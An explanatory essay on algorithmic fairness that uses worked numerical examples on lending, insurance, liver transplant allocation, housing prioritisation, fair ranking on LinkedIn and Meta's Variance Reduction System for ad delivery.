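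Suppose an accident claim costs an insurer $10,000. Careful drivers have a 2% chance of making a claim and reckless drivers a 10% chance, so fair premiums before expenses are $200 and $1,000. If 80% of group A and 50% of group B are careful, the average premium is $360 in A and $600 in B. Demographic parity would require the insurer to close that gap, for example by charging careful drivers in A more than careful drivers in B.

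Comparing only drivers who make no claim doesn't work well either. In this example, they pay an average of about $349 in group A and $583 in group B, even though each pays the right price for their risk. A driver who makes no claim has not overpaid, because insurance exists to share the cost of bad luck. Calibration instead requires that people who pay the same premium cost the insurer the same amount on average in both groups.

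This argument works for car insurance if reckless driving is a choice. It is less convincing for health insurance, where many people think the sick should not pay more, even if an insurer can predict their bills accurately.

### Who chose the goal?

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), Kasy and Abebe object to choosing among the usual criteria at all. They argue that these criteria accept the provider's goal and treat inequality as justified if it reflects "merit", which in practice means being useful for that goal. The criteria also consider only treatment within the system and ignore inequality within groups.

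If the lender could predict repayment perfectly, demographic parity would be the only group criterion it failed. The 118 applicants who would default would get no loan. If loans help people build wealth and group B was already poorer, the wealth gap between the groups could grow, as could the gap within each group. The applicants would also have had no say in whether expected repayment should decide who gets a loan.

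The best answer is probably that a fairness criterion doesn't have to correct every inequality. Hedden draws an analogy with a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but takes a larger share of a poor driver's income. A city could exempt poor drivers, but he thinks it would be better to have everyone pay the charge and cut income tax for low earners. Similarly, a government could deal with inequality through taxes, reparations or criminal justice reform, and the algorithm would only have to make fair predictions.

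This division of labour works only if somebody does the other part. A lender can't change the tax system, and a government that can may not want to. Hedden acknowledges this and says there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm that is fair in itself.

Changing who is in charge would not remove the conflict between criteria either. If the applicants owned the lender, they would still have to choose whom to lend to, and the same arithmetic would apply. But they might choose a different goal, so Kasy and Abebe's question about power remains important.

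Even a broad view of fairness can leave that question unanswered. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) argue that fairness includes how an organisation makes decisions and how respectfully it treats people, as well as who gets what. To develop measures of all three, they held workshops with nine employees of Kiva, a nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. They chose employees because employees would decide what to do with the results. Borrowers did not take part in these workshops.

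### Facts and values

Evidence could in principle settle some of these disagreements. Surveys of crime victims can help show whether arrest records overstate one group's offending. Lenders can study how much a default harms a borrower. Whether a government will compensate the people who lose out under an accurate algorithm is also a factual question, and Hedden's division of labour depends heavily on the answer.

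Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, such as how many guilty people a court should free to avoid jailing one innocent person, and whether a lender should pay to correct an injustice it did not cause. The dispute over Hedden's coins is also mainly of this kind, because people can accept his numbers and still disagree about whether a principle of fairness may apply only to groups with a history of mistreatment.

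Asking whether a measured difference is "real" mixes a factual question with a decision about what to do. Researchers may be able to find out whether people in group B truly default more often and whether discrimination in the job market is the reason. Even if both are true, the lender still has to decide whether to refuse them loans.

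## What does fairness cost when a scarce good is divided?

Whichever criterion a lender chooses, meeting it requires changing some decisions, which makes somebody worse off. Suppose the invented lender now gains 1 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses 2 on each default. The bigger loss raises its cut-off from one third to two thirds, which is still between its two scores, so it approves the same 70 people as before. Each high scorer earns it 0.4 on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2), for a total profit of 28. Each low scorer would cost it 1.4 on average (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2).

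### Three places to intervene

The lender can change its training data, its objective, or the decisions it makes from finished scores.

Reweighting, a common way to change the data, makes some past borrowers count for more when the model learns. Suppose the lender's records look like its 200 applicants, of whom 41% would repay. If repayment were unrelated to group, 41 people in each group of 100 would repay. Group A has 50 repayers, so each repayer gets a weight of 41/50, or 0.82. Group B has 32, so each repayer gets 41/32, or 1.28. People who default get 1.18 in A and 0.87 in B. With these weights, both groups have a base rate of 41%.

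Reweighting would not change whom this lender approves. A model trained on the weighted records, with the group label, would give high scorers about 0.74 in A and 0.86 in B, and low scorers 0.15 and 0.27. The values for high scorers are still above the two-thirds cutoff, and those for low scorers are still below it. Reweighting affects decisions only through the model, so a provider has to check afterwards whether it made any difference.

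A lender that changes its objective can add a penalty for unfairness:

maximise U(d) − λF(d).

Here U is profit, F is the gap in approval rates in percentage points, and λ is the lender's penalty for each point of the gap. Refusing one high scorer in A narrows the gap by a point and costs 0.4 in profit. Approving one low scorer in B does the same but costs 1.4. If λ is below 0.4, the lender changes nothing. Above that, it refuses high scorers in A until the gap closes. It never lends more to B, however large the penalty, because refusing people in A always costs less.

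The third method keeps the scores and gives each group its own cut-off. Everyone the lender approves in A has the same score, so the lender would also need a lottery to approve only some of them. This method gives the most direct control over approval rates, but it requires the lender to consider an applicant's group when deciding.

### What the lender pays

The price of fairness is the share of the objective's best value that a provider loses by following a fairness rule. Under demographic parity, the lender makes the most profit by approving 20 people in each group. A 21st approval in each would add a high scorer from A, who brings in 0.4, and a low scorer from B, who costs 1.4, so profit would fall by 1. The lender's best profit is 28 without the rule and 16 with it, so the price of fairness is (28 − 16)/28, or 43%.

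Equal opportunity costs less. The lender approves half of the people in B who would repay, so it lowers the rate for such people in A from 80% to 50% by approving 31.25 of A's high scorers on average. Equalised odds costs the most and requires the double lottery from the COMPAS discussion.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Profit | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 28 | 0% |
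| Equal opportunity | 31.25 | 20 | 20.5 | 27% |
| Demographic parity | 20 | 20 | 16 | 43% |
| Equalised odds | 33.8 | 26.5 | 12.4 | 56% |

The price of fairness includes only the lender's loss. Under demographic parity, group A also loses 30 approvals, 24 of them for people who would have repaid, and group B gains none. Only equalised odds gives group B any extra loans, about 6.5, and about five of those borrowers would default.

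These results depend heavily on the cost of a default. With a loss of 0.5, as in the first version of the lender, a high scorer is worth 0.7 and a low scorer costs only 0.2. The cheapest way to reach parity is then to approve 50 people in each group. Nobody in A loses a loan, B gains 30, and profit falls from 49 to 43, a price of 12%. The switch comes at a loss of exactly 1. Below that, the lender meets the criterion by lending more to B, and above it by lending less to A. The criterion is the same in both cases. (The extra loans may not be a favour, since 24 of the 30 new borrowers would default, which could damage their credit scores.)

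### Levelling down

Levelling down means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off while nobody else gains, as the lender does when a default costs 2. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that the way developers enforce fairness often has this result. Most group criteria require two rates to match but do not set their level, so a lender that approves nobody satisfies demographic parity. Developers then usually pick the most accurate model that meets the criterion. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy least, so developers raise some of these in one group and lower some in the other.

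Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from the beginners' guides to Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn, they used American census data and a method that builds the fairness rule into training. They enforced three criteria, and each time the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's rate fell. Reweighting German credit data with AI Fairness 360 had the same effect.

These tests do not prove that the losses were pointless, because one group's loss may have been necessary for the other's gain. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this, but complain that the way results are usually reported makes it hard to tell. If a developer reports only that a gap fell from 20 points to 5, readers cannot tell whether any group's rate rose. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite clearer evidence from computer vision, where Zietlow and colleagues found that most fairness methods narrowed the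 gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 white patients and 100 Black patients will develop cancer, and the system flags 80 of the white patients and 60 of the Black patients. The hospital lowers the threshold for Black patients until the system catches 70, then decides that it cannot handle more false alarms. It could now make the two groups equal by missing ten more cancers among white patients, but this would not help any Black patients.

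Philosophers have long used cases like this against the view that equality is good in itself. Few egalitarians hold that equality is all that matters, so most can agree that the hospital should leave the white patients' threshold alone. Levelling down also has an ugly legal history. When ordered to desegregate its swimming pools, Jackson, Mississippi, closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

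But levelling down can sometimes serve a purpose. When opponents sued to stop same-sex marriages in Benton County, Oregon, the county suspended all marriage licences until the courts settled the matter, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could similarly make a model worse for its main customers to force a company to fix it for everyone else. This would be deliberate and temporary, whereas most levelling down in software seems to be accidental.

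Their remedy is a minimum rate constraint, which requires each group's rate to reach a certain level but doesn't require the rates to match. The provider then gains nothing by lowering anyone's rate. When they applied such a rule to approvals in the census data, the rate for women rose until it matched the rate for men, and raising the minimum further increased both. Accuracy was lower than standard methods achieve at the same level of equality.

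In the lender example, this cost comes from the extra loans to group B, because eight in ten of the extra borrowers would default. A minimum approval rate of 20% changes nothing, because group B already meets it. A minimum of 30% gives B ten more loans and leaves A's 50 unchanged, but profit falls to 14, which is less than under demographic parity. At 40%, the lender makes no profit, and at 50% it loses 14.

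A minimum rate prevents pointless refusals, but it does not make the extra approvals worthwhile. It suits cancer screening better than lending, because a healthy person who gets an unnecessary scan usually loses less than a borrower who defaults. Mittelstadt and colleagues also want providers to pay for follow-up, such as more frequent screening of the group the system serves badly.

### Rules for dividing a fixed supply

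The lender's refusals in A are wasteful partly because they do not free any loans for B. But when the supply is fixed, giving less to one person can leave more for another. Operations research, the branch of mathematics that deals with planning and allocation, has several rules for dividing a fixed supply. These rules usually compare how much each party gets, without first sorting people into protected groups.

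Suppose two clinics share 100 hours on a scanner. Clinic 1 can scan three patients an hour, but clinic 2 can scan only one because its cases are more complicated.

The greatest-total rule maximises the number of patients scanned, so clinic 1 gets every hour. Max-min fairness makes the worst-off party as well off as possible, which here means scanning 75 patients at each clinic. Proportional fairness is a compromise under which no change to the division would produce total percentage gains larger than the total percentage losses. Here, it gives each clinic 50 hours.

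Alpha-fairness combines all three in one formula. If u<sub>i</sub> is what party i gets, the planner maximises

Σ<sub>i</sub> u<sub>i</sub><sup>1−α</sup>/(1 − α),

or the sum of the logarithms of u<sub>i</sub> when α is 1. A larger α gives more weight to whoever has least.

| Rule | α | Patients at clinic 1 | Patients at clinic 2 | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0% |
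| Proportional fairness | 1 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 33% |
| An intermediate rule | 2 | 110 | 63 | 173 | 42% |
| Max-min fairness | Approaches infinity | 75 | 75 | 150 | 50% |

*The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) credits the term "price of fairness" to a 2011 paper by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, who worked out how high the price can go. Their limits apply when n parties could each get the same amount if the planner favoured them completely, and when the planner can also choose any mixture of two possible divisions. The price is then at most

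1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness, and

1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness.

The limits are 11% and 9% with two parties, 67% and 47% with ten, and 96% and 81% with a hundred. The price of fairness can rise with the number of parties because one party that needs a very large amount of the good can reduce what everyone else gets. These are worst cases, and the price in a particular problem may be far lower.

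The clinics exceed the two-party limits because their best possible results differ, at 300 and 100 patients. The 2024 paper extends the limits to unequal cases like this one. The limits do not apply to the lender's 43% either, because that figure measures the lender's profit rather than what applicants receive.

*On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (2012), by the same three researchers, addresses how to design the right objective. A planner can use α to choose a point between the extremes, but must still decide what u should measure. If the clinics counted hours instead of patients, max-min fairness would split the hours equally, with 50 for each clinic.

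### Who gets a donated liver?

Deciding what to measure has been especially difficult in the UK's scheme for donated livers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver Transplantation Report*, which covers the ten years to March 2025, records 781 people on the waiting list. Since March 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme has matched adults with livers from donors who died after a brain injury. These make up about half of the livers from deceased donors. For each liver, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for the patients on the national list, and the patient with the highest score is offered it first.

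According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the health service considered three goals: putting the sickest patients first (need), choosing those who would live longest after a transplant (utility), and choosing those whose lives a transplant would extend the most (benefit). It chose benefit, which it measures by comparing a patient's predicted survival over the next five years with and without the transplant.

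Three invented patients show how these goals conflict.

| Patient | Years alive in the next five, without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain within five years | Gain over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickest | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 9 |
| Middle | 1.4 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 11 |
| Youngest | 3.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 25 |

A doctor who chose by need would pick the sickest patient, and one who chose by utility would pick the youngest. Under the scheme's definition of benefit, the liver goes to the middle patient. The scheme applies the greatest-total rule to one liver at a time. If it counted benefit over a whole lifetime, the youngest patient would gain the most by far.

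Patient groups have made this criticism. PSC Support, which represents people with the bile duct disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, argues in its *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit for younger people. It says the scheme's designers used five years because they lacked longer-term data, and that more data is now available. It also criticises the weight the score gives to age, quoting a complaint that the algorithm favours older patients because it predicts that benefit rises with age.

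*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues) compared the scheme's first two years with the previous system, which first offered livers to transplant centres by region. Under the new scheme, fewer patients died on the waiting list, and patients survived longer after joining it. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes in care may explain part of the improvement. The average improvement also does not show that younger patients benefited.

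A formal review of the scheme has since recommended changes, including scoring based on need and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable, according to PSC Support's *Response to the NLOS Review*. In December, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that implementation would come next.

In the table, counting more years of survival would give the liver to the youngest patient. The other remedy, scoring by need, would give it to the sickest, whatever their age. Counting more years would also require doctors to predict survival decades ahead, and the British Liver Trust notes that even the present predictions are difficult. Scoring by need would avoid predicting survival after the transplant, but the sickest patients may not live as long with their new livers.

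Age has also caused a dispute over donor hearts. Until December 2026, children in the UK ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). Children were waiting five times longer than adults. After pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week.

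### Strict ranking and weighted shares

Agencies that put people into priority categories must also choose whether to serve the top category completely before moving to the next or give each category a fixed share of the supply. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compare these two methods, which they call hierarchical and weighted prioritisation.

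Suppose a city has homes for ten people. It has 100 homeless refugees, 60 of them in families, and 100 other homeless people, 40 of them in families. Everyone else is a single adult. If the city puts families first, all ten places go to people in families, on average six to refugees and four to the others. Refugees are then 1.5 times as likely to get a home, although the city never considered who was a refugee. If it instead reserves seven places for families and three for single adults, refugees get 5.4 places on average and the others get 4.6, a ratio of about 1.2.

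Moon and Guha applied the same comparison to shelter figures from a large North American city in October 2024. They assumed the city could house 5% of the people in its shelters. If families always came first, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others would get housing, so refugees would have a 26% better chance. Reserving 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults would cut this advantage to 13%. The weights were arbitrary, and Moon and Guha meant the example to show how the methods work, not to evaluate the city's policy.

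The absolute gap is only about one percentage point, but refugees are 26% more likely to get housing. Moon and Guha think the ratio is closer to what applicants experience, but it can be very unstable when few people get anything. In one of their examples, 40% of one group and 1% of another receive help, and a slightly larger budget raises each rate by one percentage point. The absolute gap stays at 39 points, but the ratio falls from 40 to about 20. An agency that reports only one of these figures could easily mislead people.

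In the invented city, three fewer people in families get a home under weighted shares. If families do need housing more urgently, the smaller ratio means that fewer urgent cases are housed. But if the city put families first mainly because officials find them more sympathetic, it may lose little by housing fewer of them.

### When better ranking widens the gap

Many agencies rank people individually by predicted risk. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) show in *The Accuracy Trap* that improving these predictions can greatly increase one kind of inequality when the good being divided is very scarce.

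In their model, each person has a true risk Z. In both groups, Z follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is higher by Δ in one group. The agency cannot see Z and ranks people by a score

Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) × ε,

where ε is random noise and ρ is the ranking's fidelity, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect ranking. It selects everyone with a score above a threshold t, and scarcer resources mean a higher threshold. D is the higher-risk group's chance of selection divided by the other group's. When t is large,

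ln D ≈ t × ρ × Δ + a constant.

The formula comes from the shape of the bell curve, whose height at a distance x from the average is proportional to e<sup>−x²/2</sup>. The average scores of the two groups are ρ × Δ apart. Dividing one curve's height at t by the other's cancels the t² terms and leaves e<sup>tρΔ</sup> times a factor that does not depend on t. Far out in the tail, the ratio of the groups' chances of selection is almost the same.

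The exact figures for average risks of 0.5 and 0, which make Δ 0.5, are as follows.

| Threshold | Fidelity | Selected, higher-risk group | Selected, other group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 22.7% | 15.9% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.298% | 0.135% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.621% | 0.135% | 4.6 |

Doubling the fidelity raises the ratio modestly at the low threshold and more than doubles it at the high one, because noise had given people in the lower-risk group some chance of being selected by luck. As help becomes scarcer, the ratio rises but the absolute gap shrinks. At full fidelity, the gap falls from 15 percentage points at the low threshold to half a point at the high one.

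Moon and colleagues tested the idea on two sets of real records. The first covers 583 families involved with a child welfare agency in Toronto. A language model classified 37,201 case notes by whether they recorded progress towards the family's goals, and a family's risk score was the share of its notes that did not. When the simulated agency could help 75% of families, it selected 78% of those served by inner-city teams and 74% of the rest. When it could help only 5%, it selected 9.1% of the inner-city teams' families and 3.2% of the rest.

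Those last figures depend on about 29 families, so the ratio could change a lot if a few scores were different. The score also depends on what caseworkers write down. If inner-city teams record progress less often, the families they serve will look riskier even if those families are doing equally well.

The second set is much larger, with 118,662 white and 16,820 Black breast cancer patients in the United States. Moon and colleagues trained a model to predict death from the disease within five years, without using race as an input. When there were places for 5% of patients, the model's ranking selected 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of white patients.

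This second result is not obviously unfair. In these records, 10.7% of Black patients and 5.5% of white patients died of breast cancer within five years, so the ratio of death rates was also about two to one. If selection brings earlier treatment, the group with the higher death rate gets more help. Moon and colleagues say that their result does not depend on whether selection is a benefit or a burden. A family selected by a child welfare agency might get more support, more scrutiny or both.

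In both data sets, they simulated less accurate rankings by adding random noise to the scores, and the ratios shrank, as the model predicts. A real model with poor data may behave differently, because its errors can systematically favour one group.

They suggest that agencies report how the ratio would change with different budgets and levels of accuracy. If the ratio is very sensitive to these, an agency could put people with similar scores into broad bands and hold a lottery within each band, or it could increase the supply. Lotteries reduce the ratio by sometimes passing over people in greater need. When a perfect ranking selects one person in 20 from a single bell curve, the average risk of those selected is about 2.1 standard deviations above the population's. At half fidelity, it is about 1.0. Increasing the supply avoids this loss but requires money the agency may not have.

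Under the accounting identity, a more accurate score has less total error imbalance and miscalibration. This doesn't contradict the results above, because the identity compares people who have the same score or the same outcome, while D compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other.

Both effects occur in the bell-curve model. Among people with the same score, the higher-risk group's true risk is greater by (1 − ρ²) × Δ on average. At half fidelity and with Δ at 0.5, this difference is 0.375, so the agency treats people with different needs alike. Raising fidelity from half to full eliminates the difference, and with it this unfairness, but also raises the selection ratio from 2.2 to 4.6 at the high threshold.

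Greater accuracy can also narrow the selection gap. If the invented lender could predict repayment perfectly, it would approve 50 people in A and 32 in B, and the ratio would fall from 2.5 to about 1.6. The lender has no fixed number of loans to give out, so it could approve reliable borrowers in B whom it now refuses.

Whether a wider gap is a problem depends largely on whether the difference in risk is real. The health-care algorithm studied in 2019 predicted cost instead of illness, so predicting cost more accurately could have pushed more sick Black patients below the threshold for extra care.

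## What does fairness mean in a ranking?

When a recruiter searches for software engineers, the search engine can list everyone who matches. Nobody is rejected, so the fairness criteria for yes-or-no decisions do not apply directly. But recruiters start at the top and often stop long before the end, so candidates compete for attention. Researchers use the term "exposure" for the attention an item can expect from its position in the ranking.

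A common assumption is that exposure falls with position j like this:

exposure = 1/log<sub>2</sub>(1 + j).

A provider can replace this curve with its own figures by moving results up and down and measuring how often people look at them.

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) uses an example with six applicants for a software job. In this example, an applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find them suitable.

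| Position | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.36 |

The men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, or 45% less. Their average relevance differs by only 0.03. This difference could even come from prejudice, if three in every hundred employers dismissed a woman they would have considered if she were a man.

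Sorting job applicants by relevance still gives employers the most useful list. But the principle comes from library search, which ranks books rather than people, and coming last matters a great deal to an applicant.

### Sharing out exposure

The simplest rule is equal exposure, which requires the same average for each group and is the counterpart of demographic parity. Another is exposure in proportion to merit:

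exposure of men / relevance of men = exposure of women / relevance of women,

using each group's averages. In the sorted list, the two sides are 0.88 and 0.50. To make them equal, the men would need an average exposure of 0.56 and the women 0.54.

No single order of these six applicants satisfies either rule exactly, so the provider has to vary the order between searches. Singh and Joachims do this in three steps:

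1. Let P<sub>ij</sub> be the probability that applicant i appears at position j. These probabilities must add up to 1 for each applicant and for each position.
2. Choose the probabilities that make the list most useful to employers while meeting the fairness rule. Usefulness is the sum of P<sub>ij</sub> × relevance of i × exposure at j. Standard software solves this quickly, because both the sum and the rule are linear in the probabilities.
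3. Turn the probabilities into a lottery over complete lists, and draw a list for each employer.

The best lottery for equal exposure is a coin toss between two alternating lists, one starting with the top man and the other with the top woman. Choosing the list that starts with the man 57% of the time instead makes exposure proportional to merit.

A third approach sets minimum shares. If half the qualified applicants are women, the top two must include at least one woman, the top four at least two, and so on. This needs no lottery, but the highest-scoring man always comes first.

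| Rule | Men's average exposure | Women's average exposure | Usefulness lost to employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0% |
| Minimum share of half | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.16% |
| Proportional to merit | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.39% |
| Equal exposure | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.42% |

Fairness barely reduces the list's usefulness here because the applicants are almost equally good. If the women's relevance were only 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would lead to the same coin toss, but the list would be about 21% less useful to employers. The proportional rule would be impossible to meet, because even the bottom three places have an average exposure of 0.39, far more than the women's relevance would justify.

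Neither exposure rule does much to ensure fairness between people in the same group. In the coin toss, the top man has an average exposure of 0.82 and the third man 0.37, although their relevance differs by only 0.02. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes a stricter condition for individuals, under which a more relevant person may get more exposure, but not more per unit of relevance. With six such similar applicants, the provider could meet this condition by shuffling them completely at random, which would make the ranking about 0.8% less useful to employers.

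A lottery is also fair only on average, because somebody still comes last in any single search. To avoid confusing people, Singh and Joachims suggest showing an employer the same list each time they repeat a search.

### Re-ranking candidates on LinkedIn

LinkedIn uses minimum shares in the search tool it sells to recruiters, as *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes. A machine-learning model first scores everyone who matches a search by how likely they are to lead to a successful hire. The system then works out the shares of men and women among the matches and fills the list from the top. At each position it checks whether either sex is about to fall below its minimum. If so, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that sex. Otherwise it generally takes the highest scorer left. When 30% of the matches are women,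 the top ten must include at least three women and the top 25 at least seven.

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn showed the re-ranked lists to a randomly chosen half of its recruiters and the ordinary lists to the rest. The experiment covered hundreds of thousands of recruiters.

| Measure | Ordinary ranking | Re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches meeting the minimum shares | 33% | 95% |
| Shortfall of the worse-represented sex in the top 100 | About 23% | About 1% |
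| Messages sent and accepted | – | No significant change |

LinkedIn then introduced the re-ranking for all recruiters worldwide. The experiment is good evidence that representative lists did not discourage recruiters. It is much weaker evidence that women benefited, because Geyik and colleagues counted all messages together rather than by the recipient's sex. The totals would have been the same if recruiters had skipped the women who moved up and written to the same men as before.

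Geyik and colleagues link the rule to equal opportunity by treating everyone who matches a search as qualified. This leaves out whether the search criteria are themselves fair. A recruiter who asks for ten years of unbroken employment may exclude many mothers before LinkedIn calculates any shares.

The method can also miss the minimum shares when there are four or more groups, because several groups may each need another candidate by the same position. Combining sex with age bands easily produces that many groups. Geyik and colleagues prove that the method always meets the minimums with up to three groups, and they offer a more complicated algorithm that does so for any number of groups.

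Re-ranking needs only scores and group labels, so an employer could also use it when a language model scores the applications. An auditor of such a model should check positions as well as scores, because a bias that looks negligible in the scores might greatly reduce a group's exposure. In the example above, marking women down by 0.03 would nearly halve their exposure relative to men's. Either exposure rule would close most of that exposure gap without anyone having to establish whether the 0.03 was bias. If the score gap were large, it would matter whether bias had caused it, because the proportional rule would treat a biased score as merit.

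### Who sees a job advert?

On LinkedIn, the system ranks the people who need protection. In online advertising, it ranks adverts, and the people who may lose out are those who never see one. Whenever Facebook has space for an advert, the adverts aimed at that user compete in an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses to rank them:

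total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Small differences in this prediction can greatly change who sees an advert. Suppose an advertiser bids $1 a click for a forestry jobs advert, and Facebook predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Leaving quality aside, the advert is worth 3 cents for a man and 2 cents for a woman. If a rival advert is worth 2.5 cents for everyone, Facebook shows the forestry advert to every man and no women.

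For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts to test whether this happens in practice. They targeted adverts for eleven kinds of job at the same audience, at the same time and with the same budget, so every advert faced the same competition. The adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Audiences for housing adverts ranged from 51% to 72% Black.

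To test whether Facebook was reacting to users' clicks or making its own guesses, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. Among all American users, adverts with hidden pictures of stereotypically male interests reached an audience about 60% male, compared with about 45% for stereotypically female ones. The researchers had not asked for this difference. Facebook was therefore probably classifying the pictures automatically and choosing an audience before anyone had responded.

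An advert's budget also affected who saw it. The same advert's audience was over 55% male on a very low budget and under 45% male on a high one, presumably because other advertisers bid more for women. An employer with little money could therefore reach fewer women without knowing it.

These results cover only the researchers' own adverts, and the researchers had to infer race from where people lived because Facebook does not report it. But the results show that an advertiser can choose a neutral audience and still reach a very skewed one.

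### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. A court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*.

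VRS compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has recently seen any advert on Meta, and the actual audience is those who see this advert. Variance is the difference between them:

variance = ½ × Σ<sub>g</sub> |group g's share of the eligible audience − its share of the actual audience|.

Both shares are based on impressions, which count each time a user sees an advert. If men are 50% of the eligible audience and 40% of the actual audience, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%.

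When the users who see a housing advert differ in race or sex from its eligible audience, VRS raises or lowers its bids for particular users to reduce the difference. The software that adjusts the bids uses a summary of the user's data and the latest variance, but does not receive anyone's race or sex. Meta calculates the variance from the sex users report and an estimate of race based on surname and postcode. Baumann points out that if the system works, the result is the same as if it had used race and sex directly.

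The settlement set targets for how many housing adverts must stay within 5% or 10%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the May to August 2024 results for adverts with at least 300 impressions.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% |
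| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, as it had in Guidehouse's review of the previous four months. Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the government's consent. The firm recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied but ran no adverts of its own.

Imana and colleagues tested VRS by buying adverts for hair products, golf, colleges, insurance and finance. VRS applies to any advert that the buyer labels as housing, so they bought each advert twice, once with the label and once without. Each of the 36 pairs ran for a day, with a budget of $20 per advert. In all 18 tests of race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. Only Meta knows the true eligible audience, so the researchers estimated it from the VRS adverts themselves, which probably makes VRS look slightly better than it is. Meta's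 own paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), also reports significant improvements in simulations and live tests.

But the adverts with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. For the hair product, which Facebook would otherwise have shown mostly to Black women, both groups saw the advert less in four of six comparisons. The settlement does not forbid this kind of levelling down.

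The targets have other weaknesses. An advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has no variance by sex, because the metric counts impressions instead of people. The targets also count a tiny advert the same as a huge one. Using a sample of 32,867 political adverts as a guide, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could leave out the largest 19% of adverts, with 79% of all impressions, and still meet the 10% target for race. They do not show that Meta has done this.

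Meta chose to extend VRS to job and credit adverts, for which no court had set targets. When the researchers labelled the hair product advert as housing, about 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% they found without VRS. The voluntary version therefore seems to change the audience much less, though this comparison used only one advert.

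The researchers also tried splitting an advert's budget between groups. This reached more people in every group than VRS did, and cost advertisers less. The lost reach was therefore a result of how Meta chose to comply.

According to the Justice Department, court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta can now decide for itself whether to keep VRS. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* notes that VRS has also never covered education. The Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising* (2025) reports that a court in Washington, DC, allowed a lawsuit over education adverts to proceed in July 2025. The suit accuses Meta of steering adverts for for-profit colleges to Black users and adverts for public colleges to white users.

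### Does equal exposure lead to equal results?

Singh and Joachims use a model in which the chance of a click is exposure multiplied by relevance. For the six applicants, sorting by relevance gives the men an average click rate of 58% and the women 31%. The coin toss changes these rates to 45% and 43%. In this model, equal exposure leads to nearly equal click rates because the applicants are nearly equally relevant.

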